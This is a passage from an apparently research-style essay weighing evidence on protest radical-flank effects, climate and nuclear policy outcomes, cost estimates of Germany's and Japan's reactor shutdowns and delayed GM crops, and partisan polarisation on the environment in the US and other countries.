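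The benefit depends on people seeing the moderates as separate from the radicals. The experiments gave the groups different names and described them one after the other, which made them easy to tell apart. In real politics, opponents try to persuade the public that the groups are all the same. Simpson and colleagues expect that if opponents succeed, the gain will shrink and could become a loss. They also compared the radicals with a second peaceful group, so their results don't show how the moderates would have done on their own.

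Later tests have had mixed results. The French experiment found no benefit to a moderate climate group. *The Radical Flank*, by Dasch, Bellm and colleagues, used invented newspaper articles and found that radicals helped the moderates in a British dispute over university catering. In an American dispute over fracking, the radicals only reduced their own support.

Green European Journal's *What Happened to Germany's Climate Movement* describes both effects happening at once. Members of the German group Last Generation glued themselves to roads, which made the organisers of the Fridays for Future school strikes look like "good students". But the public debate often turned to Last Generation's methods instead of climate policy.

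### Just Stop Oil on the motorway

Just Stop Oil was a British group that wanted an end to new oil and gas licences. In November 2022 its members spent a week climbing gantries over the M25, the motorway around London, to stop traffic. Social Change Lab, a group that researches protest, knew the dates in advance, so it had the polling company YouGov survey 1,741 people just before the campaign and 1,415 of them again just after.

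Support for Friends of the Earth, the moderate group in the survey, rose from 50.3% to 52.9%. The same people answered both times, so the rise can't be due to a friendlier second sample. But other events in those two weeks could have caused it, such as the COP27 climate summit, which was in the news. Social Change Lab therefore checked whose opinions had changed, and found that people whose awareness of Just Stop Oil had risen most also tended to show the largest rise in support for Friends of the Earth.

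The link between awareness of Just Stop Oil and support for Friends of the Earth is suggestive, but people who followed the news closely would have heard more about both the blockade and the summit. Social Change Lab replies that if the summit were responsible, greater awareness of Just Stop Oil should also have gone with greater support for climate policy, and it did not. Even if the link is causal, it explains only about a third of the rise in support for Friends of the Earth. Average awareness rose by 0.21 points on the survey's scale, and each point went with 0.09 points of extra support, which accounts for about 0.02 points of the total rise of 0.06.

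There was also a hint of polarisation. As people heard more about Just Stop Oil, those who already disliked Friends of the Earth tended to become less supportive of climate policy, while those who admired it tended to become more supportive. For changes over the two weeks, this pattern could easily be due to chance. Social Change Lab adds that radicals may help moderates mainly in large movements whose factions people can tell apart, which is a reason for caution in applying the findings to smaller movements such as the one over AI.

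### School strikes and votes in Germany

Fridays for Future offers a better test, because its strikes varied a lot from place to place and elections followed. In *The relationship between the youth-led "Fridays for Future" climate movement and voting*, Fabel, Flückiger and colleagues (2024) studied 3,906 German climate protests in 2019. They knew the dates and places of the protests but had no reliable attendance figures, so they used mobile phone records to estimate how many more people than usual had travelled from each county to places with a protest that day. They then compared this estimate with the change in each county's Green vote between one election and the next.

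The Greens gained about 0.76 percentage points more in counties where participation in the climate strikes was one standard deviation higher. That is about a twentieth of their average share of 15.4%. The strikes don't seem to have raised turnout by much, so most of the new Green voters probably switched from other parties.

Environmental concern may already have been growing in some counties, producing both strikers and Green voters. However, Fabel and colleagues found no sign that the Green vote had been rising faster in counties with more strikers before the strikes began. They also used differences in rainfall between counties on 15 March 2019, the day of the first global strike. Rain keeps some students at home, and those who miss the first strike may be less likely to join later ones. Rain on one day in March shouldn't otherwise affect how adults vote months later, so it works a little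 like randomly assigning less protest to some counties.

This method gives an effect of 0.43 points, with a 95% confidence interval from almost zero to 0.85. This support is modest because neighbouring counties share the same weather and a more standard version of the calculation gave a result that was not significant. A survey of more than 76,000 adults provides stronger evidence. Where participation was higher, people living with children were more likely to say they would switch to the Greens, but people without children were not. A general shift toward the Greens in those counties should have affected both groups.

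The strikes accounted for about 7% of the Greens' gains between 2019 and 2021, according to an earlier version of the study cited in Clean Energy Wire's *Fridays for Future protests influenced parents, benefitted Green Party in German elections*. The true figure may be higher. The share of Germans who named the environment as one of the most pressing issues rose from around 10% to almost 60% during 2019, and a comparison between counties can't show how much of that rise the strikes caused.

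Last Generation's blockades had no such clear effect. *Disruptive Activism and Environmental Policy Support* (Streyczek, 2025) compared people who happened to answer a long-running survey in the two weeks before a protest in their area with people who answered in the two weeks after, adjusting for changes over the same days in areas without protests. Support for the Greens was 1.3 points higher after the protests, with a margin of error of about six points. The study could therefore have missed an effect several times as large as that of Fridays for Future, and it rules out only a very large backlash.

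Streyczek also found that concern about the environment rose a day or two before the protests, although Last Generation seldom announced them. News events had probably prompted both. Anyone who compared opinion in the week of a protest with opinion a month earlier would have attributed the rise to the protest. Streyczek cites a study by Kountouris and Williams that also found no effect from road blockades in England.

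### What one news article can't show

James Ozden objects in *Feinberg et al., 2020* that experimenters make sure everyone hears about the protest, whether moderate or extreme. In reality, most people never hear about a peaceful march. But *From Streets to Ballots* (Hussain, Shamsi and Sinha, 2024) found that climate protests increased Google searches and media coverage in Europe and the United States.

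Suppose a march reaches 1 million people and wins over 2% of them, while a blockade reaches 20 million and wins over 0.5%. The blockade is a quarter as persuasive per person but gains 100,000 supporters to the march's 20,000. If the blockade instead puts off 0.5% of the people it reaches, the movement loses 100,000 supporters, and more publicity increases the loss. Ozden's objection is therefore strong against experiments that compare extreme protest with moderate protest, but weak against the French experiment, which compared extreme protest with no protest.

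Most participants also read a single article and answered questions immediately afterwards, whereas a campaign can last for years. Small effects might add up, or each might fade before the next protest. Valentim argues in *Repeated Exposure and Protest Outcomes* that repetition was an important part of how Fridays for Future influenced voters. A movement can also grow by recruiting one person in a thousand, an effect that a survey of a thousand people would almost certainly miss.

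Legislators are harder still to study this way, because they care about which voters will reward or punish them and about what their party wants. A minister could therefore ignore a popular protest or give in to an unpopular one. The nearest evidence comes from what German politicians said in public. *The impact of local protests on political elite communication* (Schürmann, 2023) analysed 292,949 of their Facebook posts along with parliamentary debates. According to the Climate Emergency Fund's summary, members with more school strikes in their districts posted more about the climate and engaged more with climate policy in debates. Fabel and colleagues found a similar response on Twitter, where Green members reacted more than twice as strongly as the rest. But a post commits a politician to very little, and neither study shows that any legislator voted differently.

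### Britain's net-zero target and its protest laws

In April 2019 Extinction Rebellion occupied parts of central London for eleven days, and police made more than 1,100 arrests. On 1 May the House of Commons declared a climate emergency. By the end of June, Britain had a legal target of net-zero emissions by 2050.

The government had begun work on a net-zero target before the protests, although the timing makes them look decisive. On 15 October 2018, shortly after the UN's climate science panel had reported on the dangers of 1.5°C of warming, ministers asked their official advisers, the Committee on Climate Change, about a date for reaching net zero. Extinction Rebellion launched two weeks later. The committee recommended 2050 after months of analysis, and Parliament only had to change "80%" to "100%" in the Climate Change Act of 2008. Theresa May was also about to leave office as prime minister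 and wanted a legacy.

Protest probably made the change quicker and easier. The Treasury was worried about the cost, but with climate change so prominent in the news, few politicians wanted to object, and the Commons passed the target without a vote. The target's content owed more to the committee than to the protesters, who wanted zero emissions by 2025. Harrison's estimate that protest raised the chance of stronger British climate policies by 40–70 percentage points therefore looks too high for this target. The agreement between the parties didn't last. In October 2025 the Conservative leader, Kemi Badenoch, promised to repeal the 2008 Act.

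Protest had a much clearer effect on protest law. A 2022 Act set a maximum sentence of ten years for causing a public nuisance and let police restrict noisy demonstrations. A 2023 Act made it a crime for protesters to lock themselves to people or objects, or to interfere with major roads and other key infrastructure. Ministers cited Extinction Rebellion, Just Stop Oil and the related group Insulate Britain to justify these laws. In July 2024 a judge sentenced five people to four or five years in prison for planning the M25 blockade, the campaign covered by Social Change Lab's survey. An appeal court later shortened the sentences.

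Just Stop Oil announced in March 2025 that it would end its disruptive protests, saying that its first demand had become government policy. The Labour government had promised to issue no new oil and gas licences, but it kept the protest laws. This roughly fits the experiments, since people can accept a demand and still want to punish the activists who made it. The laws are also a form of backfire that opinion surveys don't measure. They apply to every cause, so they also restrict other movements.

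### Fuel taxes in France and Washington State

France had taxed carbon since 2014 and by 2018 charged €44.60 per tonne of carbon dioxide. Fuel taxes were due to rise again in January 2019, by about 6.5 cents a litre for diesel and 2.9 cents for petrol. On 17 November 2018, more than 280,000 people in yellow safety vests blocked roads and roundabouts across the country. The government suspended the increase on 4 December and soon cancelled it, and the carbon tax stayed at its 2018 rate for years.

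The yellow vests were rebelling against a climate tax that successive governments had designed, not against climate protesters. Most of the money went into the general budget, many rural drivers had no practical alternative to a car, and President Macron had recently cut taxes on wealth. The revolt is good evidence that a climate tax can fail if people think it is unfair, but it provides little evidence about whether marches or road blockades turn the public against climate policy.

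The yellow vest protests also don't fit the activist's dilemma well. The protesters blocked roads for weeks and some of them rioted, yet about seven in ten French people supported them in early December. One possible reason comes from a Dutch experiment by De Kleer, De Vries and van Teutem, in which people were more supportive of the same protest action when the movement behind it criticised environmental policy than when it was pro-environment. Climate activists may therefore lose more public support for blocking a road than their opponents do.

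In Washington State, environmental groups disagreed about how to tax carbon. In 2016 a campaign founded by the economist Yoram Bauman put a carbon tax on the ballot. The tax would have started at $15 a ton in July 2017, risen to $25 a year later and then climbed slowly towards $100. The state would have returned the money by cutting its sales tax, reducing taxes on manufacturers and giving rebates to low-income working families. Bauman hoped a tax that didn't enlarge the government would appeal to conservatives.

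The Sierra Club's state chapter and several other green groups declined to back the proposed tax, and the state's main labour federation opposed it. They wanted to spend the revenue on clean energy and on the communities that pollution and climate change hurt most. State forecasters expected the tax to lose money, but its supporters disputed this. It lost with about 41% of the vote.

The green groups probably didn't decide the result, because their support would have had to change the minds of almost one in six people who voted no. In 2018 many of them backed a carbon fee they had designed, which would have spent the money as they wished, but it won only about 43% of the vote. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because oil companies spent around $30 million to defeat the second measure, far more than opponents had spent on the first. Still, voters rejected both the measure that would have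 returned the money and the one that would have spent it.

The movement had more influence over the kind of policy the state eventually adopted. In 2021 legislators passed a cap on emissions that makes large polluters buy permits, and the state spends most of the proceeds on climate and clean energy projects. This was much closer to what the green groups had wanted than to Bauman's tax, and in 2024 about 62% of voters rejected an attempt to repeal it. The result partly vindicates the groups' political judgement, although companies only began paying for their emissions in January 2023, five and a half years after the 2016 tax would have started.

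## Estimates of the benefits lost and the harms avoided

Researchers who count the lives or money lost when a country gives up a technology have to estimate what would have happened if the country had kept it, and their results depend mostly on how they make that estimate. Similarly, nobody knows how much carbon dioxide Washington State's rejected carbon tax would have prevented, because the tax never took effect.

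### How the estimates work

The basic calculation is

loss = (actual harm − harm in the alternative) × value per unit of harm.

Suppose a country closed its nuclear reactors, and its power plants emit 100 million tonnes of carbon dioxide in a year instead of the 80 million they would have emitted had the reactors stayed open. If each tonne does $50 of damage to the climate, the extra 20 million tonnes do $1 billion of damage. At $190 a tonne, the central figure the EPA adopted in 2023, the damage is $3.8 billion.

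Economists put a price on deaths by looking at what people will pay to avoid small risks. If 10,000 people would each pay $790 to avoid a 1-in-10,000 chance of dying, together they would pay $7.9 million to prevent one death on average. That sum is called the value of a statistical life. Economists usually apply the same value to every death, although air pollution mostly kills people who are already old or ill.

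The actual harm is fairly easy to measure, but what would have happened otherwise can be much harder to estimate. When a reactor closes early, researchers can look up how much electricity it used to generate. For a reactor that nobody ordered, they have to guess whether anyone would have built it, how large it would have been and what it would have replaced.

### Germany's closed reactors

Germany provides the most reliable estimate, because it closed working reactors for political reasons and kept detailed records of what replaced them. In *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out*, Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha (2019) studied the ten of Germany's seventeen reactors that closed between 2011 and 2017. They trained a machine-learning model on hourly records to predict each power plant's output from demand, weather and fuel prices, then ran it with and without the closures.

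The closures removed about 53 terawatt-hours of nuclear electricity a year. Hard coal replaced 28.5 terawatt-hours of this, imports 10.2 and gas 8.3, with brown coal supplying most of the rest. Burning more fossil fuel released an extra 36.3 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, and the resulting air pollution killed about 1,100 people a year.

| Effect of the closures | Cost, $ billion a year |
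|---|---|
| Deaths from air pollution | 8.7 |
| Climate damage, at $50 a tonne | 1.8 |
| More expensive generation | 1.6 |
| Illness from air pollution | 0.2 |
| Less nuclear waste and accident risk | −0.2 |
| Total (differs slightly because of rounding) | 12.2 |

Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha (2022) published a journal version under the same title with a lower cost estimate, €3–8 billion a year. Currency explains a little of the drop, since $12.2 billion was about €11 billion in 2017. The newer version also used data up to 2019. Most of the rest probably comes from how the researchers valued pollution deaths, because the 2019 paper's own checks had already produced similar numbers. Valuing a life at $3 million instead of $7.9 million cut the total to $6.4 billion. Using readings from air pollution monitors instead of the plants' reported emissions cut the cost of deaths from $8.7 billion to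 $4.3 billion, which implies about 540 deaths a year. The figure of 1,100 deaths therefore belongs with the older, higher estimate, and quoting it alongside the newer one would be misleading.

Jarvis and colleagues calculated how likely a reactor accident would have to be to justify the closures. At $12 billion a year, the closures would cost about $250 billion over 21 years, while the highest estimates of the cost of Fukushima are around $750 billion. The closures would therefore break even if they prevented a one-in-three chance of an accident in Germany as costly as Fukushima during those years. At the bottom of the published range, €3 billion a year, the break-even chance is nearly 10%.

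The real chance was probably far lower. One cited study estimates a 50% chance of an accident at least that bad somewhere in the world within 60 to 150 years. Germany had less than 4% of the world's reactors, so if its reactors were as risky as the average, the chance of such an accident there over 21 years was at most about 1%. The closures fail this test unless people would pay many times the average loss to avoid a disaster.

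The German estimate is weakest in its assumptions about wind and solar power. *Nuclear phase-out* (Loiacono, Rizzo and Secomandi, 2025) compares Germany with a weighted mix of other European countries whose emissions had followed a similar path before the closures. Germany's emissions from fossil fuels were higher than the mix's for several years, but the gap began to shrink in 2017 and was gone by 2023. The paper attributes this to the growth of renewables. An earlier study by Renuart and Li used a similar method on data up to 2019 and found a lasting increase in emissions.

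The closures may still have been doing harm after the gap disappeared. If Germany would have built the same wind and solar farms anyway, keeping the reactors would have let it burn less coal, and its emissions in 2023 would have been lower. The closures stopped adding emissions only if they caused the extra renewables. Jarvis and colleagues tested a version of this by assuming that the phase-out had prompted a large increase in renewable power, and their estimate of the annual cost fell only from $12.2 billion to $10.4 billion. Kunz and Weigt, in *Germany's Nuclear Phase Out*, described the early effects as "modest", but they looked mainly at whether the electricity system would keep working smoothly, which it did.

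Campaigners and the nuclear industry quote larger numbers. In *Graveyard silence or calm before the storm?*, the pro-nuclear environmental group WePlanet puts the death toll at almost 20,000 by 2023. At 1,100 deaths a year, the toll would be about 14,000, though reactors that closed after 2017 could account for some of the difference. The group's cost figure is weaker. In *The German Nuclear Phase-Out* (2025), it multiplied 730 million extra tonnes of carbon dioxide by €78, the price of an EU emissions permit in September 2025, to get nearly €57 billion. WePlanet later revised this to €74 billion, which at the same price implies about 950 million tonnes. But permits cost less than €10 for much of the 2010s, so utilities paid far less than that. Much of what they did pay went to governments as revenue, so it was not a loss to society.

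Foro Nuclear's *Nuclear energy could have saved Germany €332 Billion, according to research* (2024) reports a study by Jan Emblemsvåg, a Norwegian professor, who compared Germany's actual energy policy with keeping its old reactors and building new ones. This alternative is much less certain because it depends on what new German reactors would have cost. A cost overrun like Vogtle's could erase much of the saving.

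### Cold weather in Japan

All of Japan's reactors were idle by May 2012, and utilities replaced their output mostly with imported fossil fuels. This made electricity more expensive, so people used less of it, and most Japanese homes rely on electricity for heating. Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi (2019), in *The Unintended Effects from Halting Nuclear Power Production*, looked for deaths from cold, a less obvious effect of the shutdown than deaths from air pollution.

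Electricity prices rose by very different amounts across regions, which made it possible to estimate the effect of higher prices. By the end of 2014, they had risen 38% in the Tokyo region and 33% in Hokkaido, but only 15% in Chugoku, which had hardly used nuclear power. Using monthly data from 21 large cities, the researchers found that a 10% price rise reduced household electricity use by about 3% after two months, and that freezing weather killed more people when electricity was more expensive. They estimated that higher prices led to at least 1,280 deaths in those cities from 2011 to 2014. The cities have 28% of Japan's population, so the same rate nationwide would mean over 4,500 deaths.

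The national figure is much less certain than the city figure because it assumes that cold and high prices affect people in small towns the same way they affect people in cities. The shutdown also did not cause all of the price increase. Prices rose 14% even in Okinawa, which had no reactors, partly because oil was expensive.

The abstract of the 2019 version claimed that more people had died from higher electricity prices than from the accident. The revised abstract of December 2022 omits this claim, but the introduction still makes the comparison, using a projection of 130 deaths from radiation. Whether the claim holds depends on whether deaths among evacuees are included. Even the cautious estimate of 1,280 deaths from higher prices is about ten times the projected radiation deaths. But *The effect of TMI on the electric grid* (Poberejsky and Gex, 2024) cites a Japanese government count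 of 2,313 deaths among evacuees from causes other than radiation. If these count as deaths from the accident, the shutdown was deadlier only if the national estimate of 4,500 is roughly right.

Some of the evacuees who died might have lived if officials had moved fewer people, so their deaths are partly due to the response to the accident. None of these figures include deaths from air pollution. Poberejsky and Gex cite an estimate that pollution from Japan's shutdown killed about 23,000 people between 2011 and 2017. Even if the true number were half that, pollution would have killed more people than the accident, the evacuation and the cold combined.

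### Reactors that nobody built

The largest estimates are for reactors that never existed. Makarin, Qian and Wang (2024), in *The Political Economic Determinants of Nuclear Power*, a preliminary paper, estimated how many plants the world lost because of Chernobyl. They compared growth before and after 1986 in the 34 countries that had ever had a nuclear plant. The average country added 0.301 fewer reactors a year after the accident. Over 38 years, that comes to

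0.301 × 34 × 38 ≈ 389.

They then used satellite measurements of haze to estimate how much cleaner the air became in the nearest city when a nuclear plant opened. From this they estimated that each plant saved 816,058 life-years. At that rate, 389 plants would save about 318 million life-years, though they warn that the total "should not be interpreted literally".

One problem is that the 389 figure is for reactors, while the life-years are per plant, and many plants have more than one reactor. The United States has 93 reactors at 54 plants, or about 1.7 per plant.

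A bigger problem is that the estimate assumes the earlier growth would have continued. It includes 173 missing American reactors, but American utilities had almost stopped applying for construction permits by 1977, nine years before Chernobyl. The reactors that opened in the early 1980s were the last of those ordered before the decline. Chernobyl could not have caused that decline, although utilities might have started ordering again without it.

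| Assumption | Missing plants | Life-years lost, millions |
|---|---|---|
| As published | 389 | 318 |
| 1.7 reactors per plant | 226 | 184 |
| Same, without the missing American reactors | 125 | 102 |

Even the last row is probably too high. France was getting about 70% of its electricity from reactors by the late 1980s, so it could not have kept building at the old rate without finding many new customers abroad. The result also changes a lot with the statistical method. Adjusting for each country's income or long-term trend gives a drop of 0.6–0.7 reactors a year, which would imply roughly 790 to 880 missing reactors, compared with the 441 that exist worldwide today.

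The total is unreliable, but the paper has better evidence of another harm, the continued use of aging reactors. After Chernobyl, the average age of reactors in democracies rose by almost four years relative to reactors elsewhere, and older reactors have more accidents. In an earlier summary, *The Political Economic Effect of Chernobyl on Nuclear Energy Investment*, Qian (2023) also concludes that construction delays kept older, less safe plants in use. Fear of accidents may therefore have left people living near more dangerous reactors than they otherwise would have.

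Poberejsky and Gex made a similar estimate for Three Mile Island. They compared the United States with a mix of other countries and concluded that, without the accident, the United States would have about 200 more reactors today. They also argued that the accident discouraged research, and that reactors would otherwise have become about three times as powerful. In their alternative history, the United States stops burning coal for electricity by 2002 and gas by 2010, which prevents 55 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide emissions and 2.3 million deaths from air pollution between 1979 and 2020.

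The increase in reactor size is hard to believe. The largest reactors of the late 1970s produced nearly 1.5 gigawatts, and even the countries that kept building reactors have not built one three times as powerful. The argument relies on a fall in patents for obtaining energy from radioactive sources, but reactor patents are in a separate category that had no comparable fall. The 200 extra reactors are also doubtful, because utilities made 40% of their cancellations before the accident, and slow growth in electricity demand caused many of the later ones.

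The two estimates also contradict each other. Makarin and colleagues attribute 141 million lost life-years in the United States to Chernobyl. If each pollution death shortens a life by about ten years, that is about 14 million deaths. But Poberejsky and Gex found that replacing nearly all American coal and gas power would have saved only 2.3 million lives, over a slightly longer period. The larger estimate seems especially implausible.

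The true loss may still have been large. A National Research Council study, cited in Scientific American's *Chernobyl Didn't Kill Nuclear Power*, found that replacing America's 104 reactors with coal plants in 2005 would have caused thousands of extra deaths a year. If another 50 reactors had replaced coal plants from the 1980s on, when coal plants were dirtier, they would probably have saved tens of thousands of lives by now. This estimate doesn't show how many of those 50 the country lost because of protest or the accident, and how many because nobody needed the electricity.

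### Delayed crops

In the best-known estimate for GM crops, the economists Justus Wesseler and David Zilberman calculated in 2014 that India had lost about 1.4 million life-years over the previous decade because of the delay in approving Golden Rice. They also calculated that the rice's drawbacks would have to amount to at least $199 million a year to justify the delay. They took this figure as a measure of the opposition's power.

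Their calculation treats the rice as available since about 2000, but breeders were still fixing its technical problems during the decade that followed, so Indian farmers had no finished variety to plant. Approval alone would not have saved those 1.4 million life-years. Supporters of the rice reply that strict rules on field trials also slowed the breeding. This is plausible, but then the rules account only for the loss during the extra years of breeding they caused. The estimate also depends on how many families would have chosen to eat yellow rice and on what other vitamin A programmes would have achieved.

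The losses from delaying a crop are easier to estimate when it is nearly ready. In 2017 Wesseler, Zilberman and two colleagues estimated that each year of delay in approving an insect-resistant cowpea would cost Nigeria $33–46 million and lead to 100–3,000 deaths. The thirtyfold range for deaths reflects how little anyone knows about how better harvests affect child survival. Nigeria approved the cowpea in 2019.

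The main loss for Europe may be environmental. Emma Kovak, Dan Blaustein-Rejto and Matin Qaim estimated in 2022 that growing GM crops widely in the EU would reduce greenhouse gas emissions by 33 million tonnes a year, close to the annual increase from Germany's reactor closures. Most of the saving would come from higher yields in Europe, which would let farmers elsewhere clear less forest. The estimate depends on many linked assumptions, and Europe would get little of the benefit if its GM crops raised yields less than expected.

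### Harms that regulation avoided

Regulation has also saved many lives, and the estimates of these benefits use the same method. In 2011 the EPA estimated that the 1990 amendments to the Clean Air Act would prevent about 230,000 early deaths in 2020. It put the benefits for 2020 at about $2 trillion and the costs at $65 billion.

The EPA was evaluating its own rules, and it compared them with an America that had kept its pollution controls at 1990 levels. Without the rules, states would probably have tightened some controls anyway, and cheap gas would have displaced some coal. But the estimated benefits are about thirty times the costs, so the rules would still be worthwhile if the EPA had overstated the benefits tenfold. The environmental movement was only one cause of the amendments. If it raised their chance of passing by 5 percentage points, its expected contribution was 11,500 lives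 saved in 2020, about ten times the higher estimate of annual deaths from Germany's closures.

The phase-out of CFCs is another large success. Researchers estimated in 2021 that the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that restricted these chemicals, will prevent 2.3 million deaths from skin cancer among Americans born between 1890 and 2100. This estimate has a similar weakness to the Three Mile Island one. The researchers compared the treaty with a world in which nobody ever controlled CFCs and their use kept growing. Governments would probably have acted at some point as the ozone layer thinned, so the treaty should be credited only with the deaths prevented by restricting CFCs earlier.

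The reactor and CFC estimates both extrapolate a trend, so an objection to extrapolation applies equally to both. The science is firmer for CFCs, because chemists knew how the chemicals destroyed ozone, while the number of reactors depended on utilities' orders. Protest was a minor cause of the treaty. Harrison put its contribution to the stricter rules of the 1990s at 1–10 percentage points. If that applied to the whole treaty, protest would account for 23,000 to 230,000 of the 2.3 million lives saved.

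Slow action on climate change also does harm. The world emits roughly 38 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide a year from fossil fuels and industry. A campaign that brought forward by one year a policy cutting these emissions by 1% would prevent 380 million tonnes, or about $72 billion of damage at $190 a tonne, before subtracting the cost of the policy. If the campaign instead provoked a backlash that delayed the policy by a year, it would cause the same amount of damage. Burning less fossil fuel also cleans the air. Jos Lelieveld and colleagues estimated in 2023 that air pollution from fossil fuels kills about five million people a year, so the health benefits of faster climate action could be very large even if carbon dioxide turned out to warm the climate less than expected.

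### Who was responsible

Even a perfect estimate of the loss from a closure would not show how much of it a movement caused. As at Shoreham, the outcome in Germany may have required both an accident and determined opponents, so the loss can't be split between them into shares that add up to 100%.

Accidents clearly influenced decisions to abandon nuclear power. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) notes that Italy's exit followed directly from Chernobyl, while phase-outs in Germany, Switzerland and Belgium took hold only after Fukushima. But France and Britain kept nuclear power after the same accidents. In Germany, the Greens had helped negotiate a government plan in 2000 to close the country's reactors, and about 250,000 people protested in the weeks after Fukushima. The accident probably decided when Germany acted, and the anti-nuclear movement helps explain why it reacted so strongly.

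Harrison put the effect of protest on Germany's phase-out at 10–30 percentage points. Applying that range to the estimated 1,100 deaths a year gives 110 to 330 deaths a year attributable to protest. The range would be higher if it included the Green Party's influence, and about half as high if it used the lower estimate of deaths.

Politicians also chose what would replace the reactors. The deaths came from coal smoke, and Angela Merkel's government could have closed reactors more slowly or coal plants more quickly. In 2020 Germany set a deadline of 2038 for ending coal power, sixteen years after its planned exit from nuclear. Many anti-nuclear campaigners also opposed coal, but the order of the two phase-outs greatly affected the number of deaths.

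Fossil fuel companies stood to gain from Germany's nuclear phase-out. Jarvis and colleagues found that the closures raised annual profits by about $0.4 billion at brown coal plants and $0.3 billion at hard coal plants. The country's four nuclear utilities owned many fossil fuel plants, but they still opposed the phase-out because nuclear plants lost $1.6 billion in profit. They were therefore not what Yandle calls bootleggers, who support a regulation because they profit from it.

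There is better evidence of lobbying in the United States. Makarin and colleagues found that fossil fuel companies' campaign donations rose by about 40% relative to other companies' in the election cycle of the Chernobyl accident. The increase was significant only at the 10% level, and it came mainly from more companies donating, not from larger donations. After the accident, members of Congress tended to vote against nuclear power more often when they received more fossil fuel money, especially on close votes. Because the study compares each member with his or her own record, donations to longtime opponents of nuclear power can't alone explain this pattern. But companies may have given more to members who were already changing their minds.

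Newspapers that relied more on fossil fuel advertising published more anti-nuclear articles in the months after Chernobyl, although fossil fuel companies didn't buy more advertising. In Britain, members of Parliament sponsored by miners' unions began to give many more speeches against nuclear power. Members sponsored by other unions did not, and those sponsored by the miners didn't talk more about health in general, so a sudden concern for public safety probably doesn't explain the change. The miners' unions had lost a long strike the year before and wanted to protect coal jobs.

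Together, these findings are fairly good evidence that fossil fuel interests took advantage of the accident, but much weaker evidence that lobbying stopped reactors. Parliament rarely voted on nuclear power, and by 1986 American utilities had ordered no new reactors for years, so Congress had few left to block. Lobbyists could have made a revival less likely by keeping rules strict or subsidies low, but the study doesn't estimate how many reactors that prevented.

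## Surveys and voting records on how the environment became a partisan issue

Fossil fuel companies also figure in most accounts of how Americans came to split by party over the environment. The split is fairly recent. In 1990 more than 70% of both Republicans and Democrats thought the government spent too little on the environment, and the Senate passed that year's amendments to the Clean Air Act by 89 votes to 11. In 2022 Congress passed the largest climate law in the country's history with no Republican votes.

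### How far apart the parties have moved

The spending figures come from the General Social Survey, a survey of Americans that has included the same question since the 1970s. At first, support for more spending was usually about ten points higher among Democrats than among Republicans. The gap narrowed in the 1980s as support rose in both parties. According to The Society Pages, McCright, Xiao and Dunlap studied the answers up to 2012 and found that the gap grew substantially after 1990. Republican support fell steeply, while Democratic support barely changed.

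Republicans and Democrats in Congress also moved apart on the environment. The League of Conservation Voters, an environmental campaign group, picks important votes each year and scores members by how often they take its side. *The Political Divide on Climate Change* (Dunlap, McCright and Yarosh, 2016) charts each party's average score from 1970 to 2015. Republicans scored only modestly lower than Democrats at first, but by 2015 they opposed the League almost unanimously. The scores probably exaggerate the split a little, because the League has no reason to pick votes on which everyone agrees.

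Beliefs about global warming divided later. Dunlap and colleagues also collected Gallup's polls, which include these results:

| Share who agree | Republicans | Democrats | Gap, points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effects of warming have begun, 1997 | 48% | 52% | 4 |
| Effects of warming have begun, 2008 | 42% | 76% | 34 |
| Effects of warming have begun, 2016 | 41% | 75% | 34 |
| Humans are the main cause, 2001 | 53% | 70% | 17 |
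| Humans are the main cause, 2010 | 31% | 68% | 37 |
| Humans are the main cause, 2016 | 43% | 84% | 41 |

The partisan gap on whether warming had begun grew mostly because Democrats became convinced that it had, while the gap on its cause grew until 2010 because Republicans became more doubtful. A widening gap can therefore reflect support a movement has gained as well as support it has lost.

The parties are still far apart. Pew Research Center (2026) found that 68% of Democrats but only 22% of Republicans think climate change is doing a lot of harm to people in the United States. It also found that 87% of Democrats and 31% of Republicans want the federal government to do more, a gap that has been at least 51 points since Pew first asked in 2018. In the same survey, three-quarters of Democrats and 21% of Republicans attributed warming mostly to human activity, according to NCSE's *The latest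 Pew Research Center survey on climate change* (2026). That 54-point gap isn't directly comparable with the table because Pew offers more answers to choose from. In 2026 Gallup found that 64% of all Americans blamed human activity, only slightly more than the 61% it found in 2001.

Climate change divides the parties much more than other environmental problems do. *A Cooling Climate for Change* (Guber, 2013) compared Gallup polls from 1990, 2000 and 2010 and found that by 2010 global warming was the most partisan of the national problems listed. Gallup figures in the Miami Herald (2026) show that only 6% of Republicans worry a great deal about climate change, while 38% worry that much about polluted drinking water. Nearly half of Republicans under 30 think the government is doing too little about the climate, compared with 21% of those over 50, according to Insurance Journal's *Americans Doubt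 Countries Will Do Enough to Tame Climate Change* (2026).

Some of the change in these numbers depends on who is president. Washington State University's *Public support for environmental spending hinges on White House* reports that Republicans turn against environmental spending when a Democrat takes office, because they expect the new government to go too far. This can't explain all of the change, because the partisan gap on whether warming had begun grew from 12 points in 2001 to 34 in 2008, while George W. Bush was president.

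### How other countries compare

Caldwell, Cohen and Vivyan (2024), in *Long-run trends in partisan polarization of climate policy-relevant attitudes across countries*, used surveys from 36 countries between 1993 and 2020. They measured how well they could predict people's answers from the party they supported:

R² = 1 − (variation among supporters of the same party ÷ total variation)

The result is 0 if party support doesn't help predict answers and 1 if it predicts every answer. The measure also adjusts for the number of parties.

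Party became a better predictor of concern about climate change in 14 countries: the United States, Australia, Britain, Canada, New Zealand and nine others in Western Europe. It stayed a poor predictor in the other 22 countries, many of them in Eastern Europe, Asia or Latin America. In the United States, Australia and New Zealand, party came to predict concern about the climate better than it predicted views on economic policy.

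In the English-speaking countries, supporters of the main parties disagreed over how dangerous climate change was. In Western Europe the sharper disagreement was over whether to accept higher prices, higher taxes or a lower standard of living to protect the environment, and much of it was between Greens and right-wing populists. Existing disagreements in these countries had come to follow party lines, but people did not disagree more than before.

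The American split is therefore extreme but not unique. In 2021, Pew found no significant left-right gap in Britain, France or Spain in people's willingness to change their lives to limit climate change. Caldwell and colleagues, however, found that concern had become more closely tied to party in all three countries. Both findings can be true because comparing left with right misses some differences between individual parties.

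Economic interests may explain part of the pattern. *Understanding the Political and Psychological Roots of Climate Misinformation* (Stecuła, Cook and colleagues, 2025) notes that belief in climate change tends to split along left-right lines in countries that depend heavily on fossil fuels, such as the United States, Australia and Brazil. In Germany the mainstream parties have agreed on the science, although the far-right AfD now challenges them.

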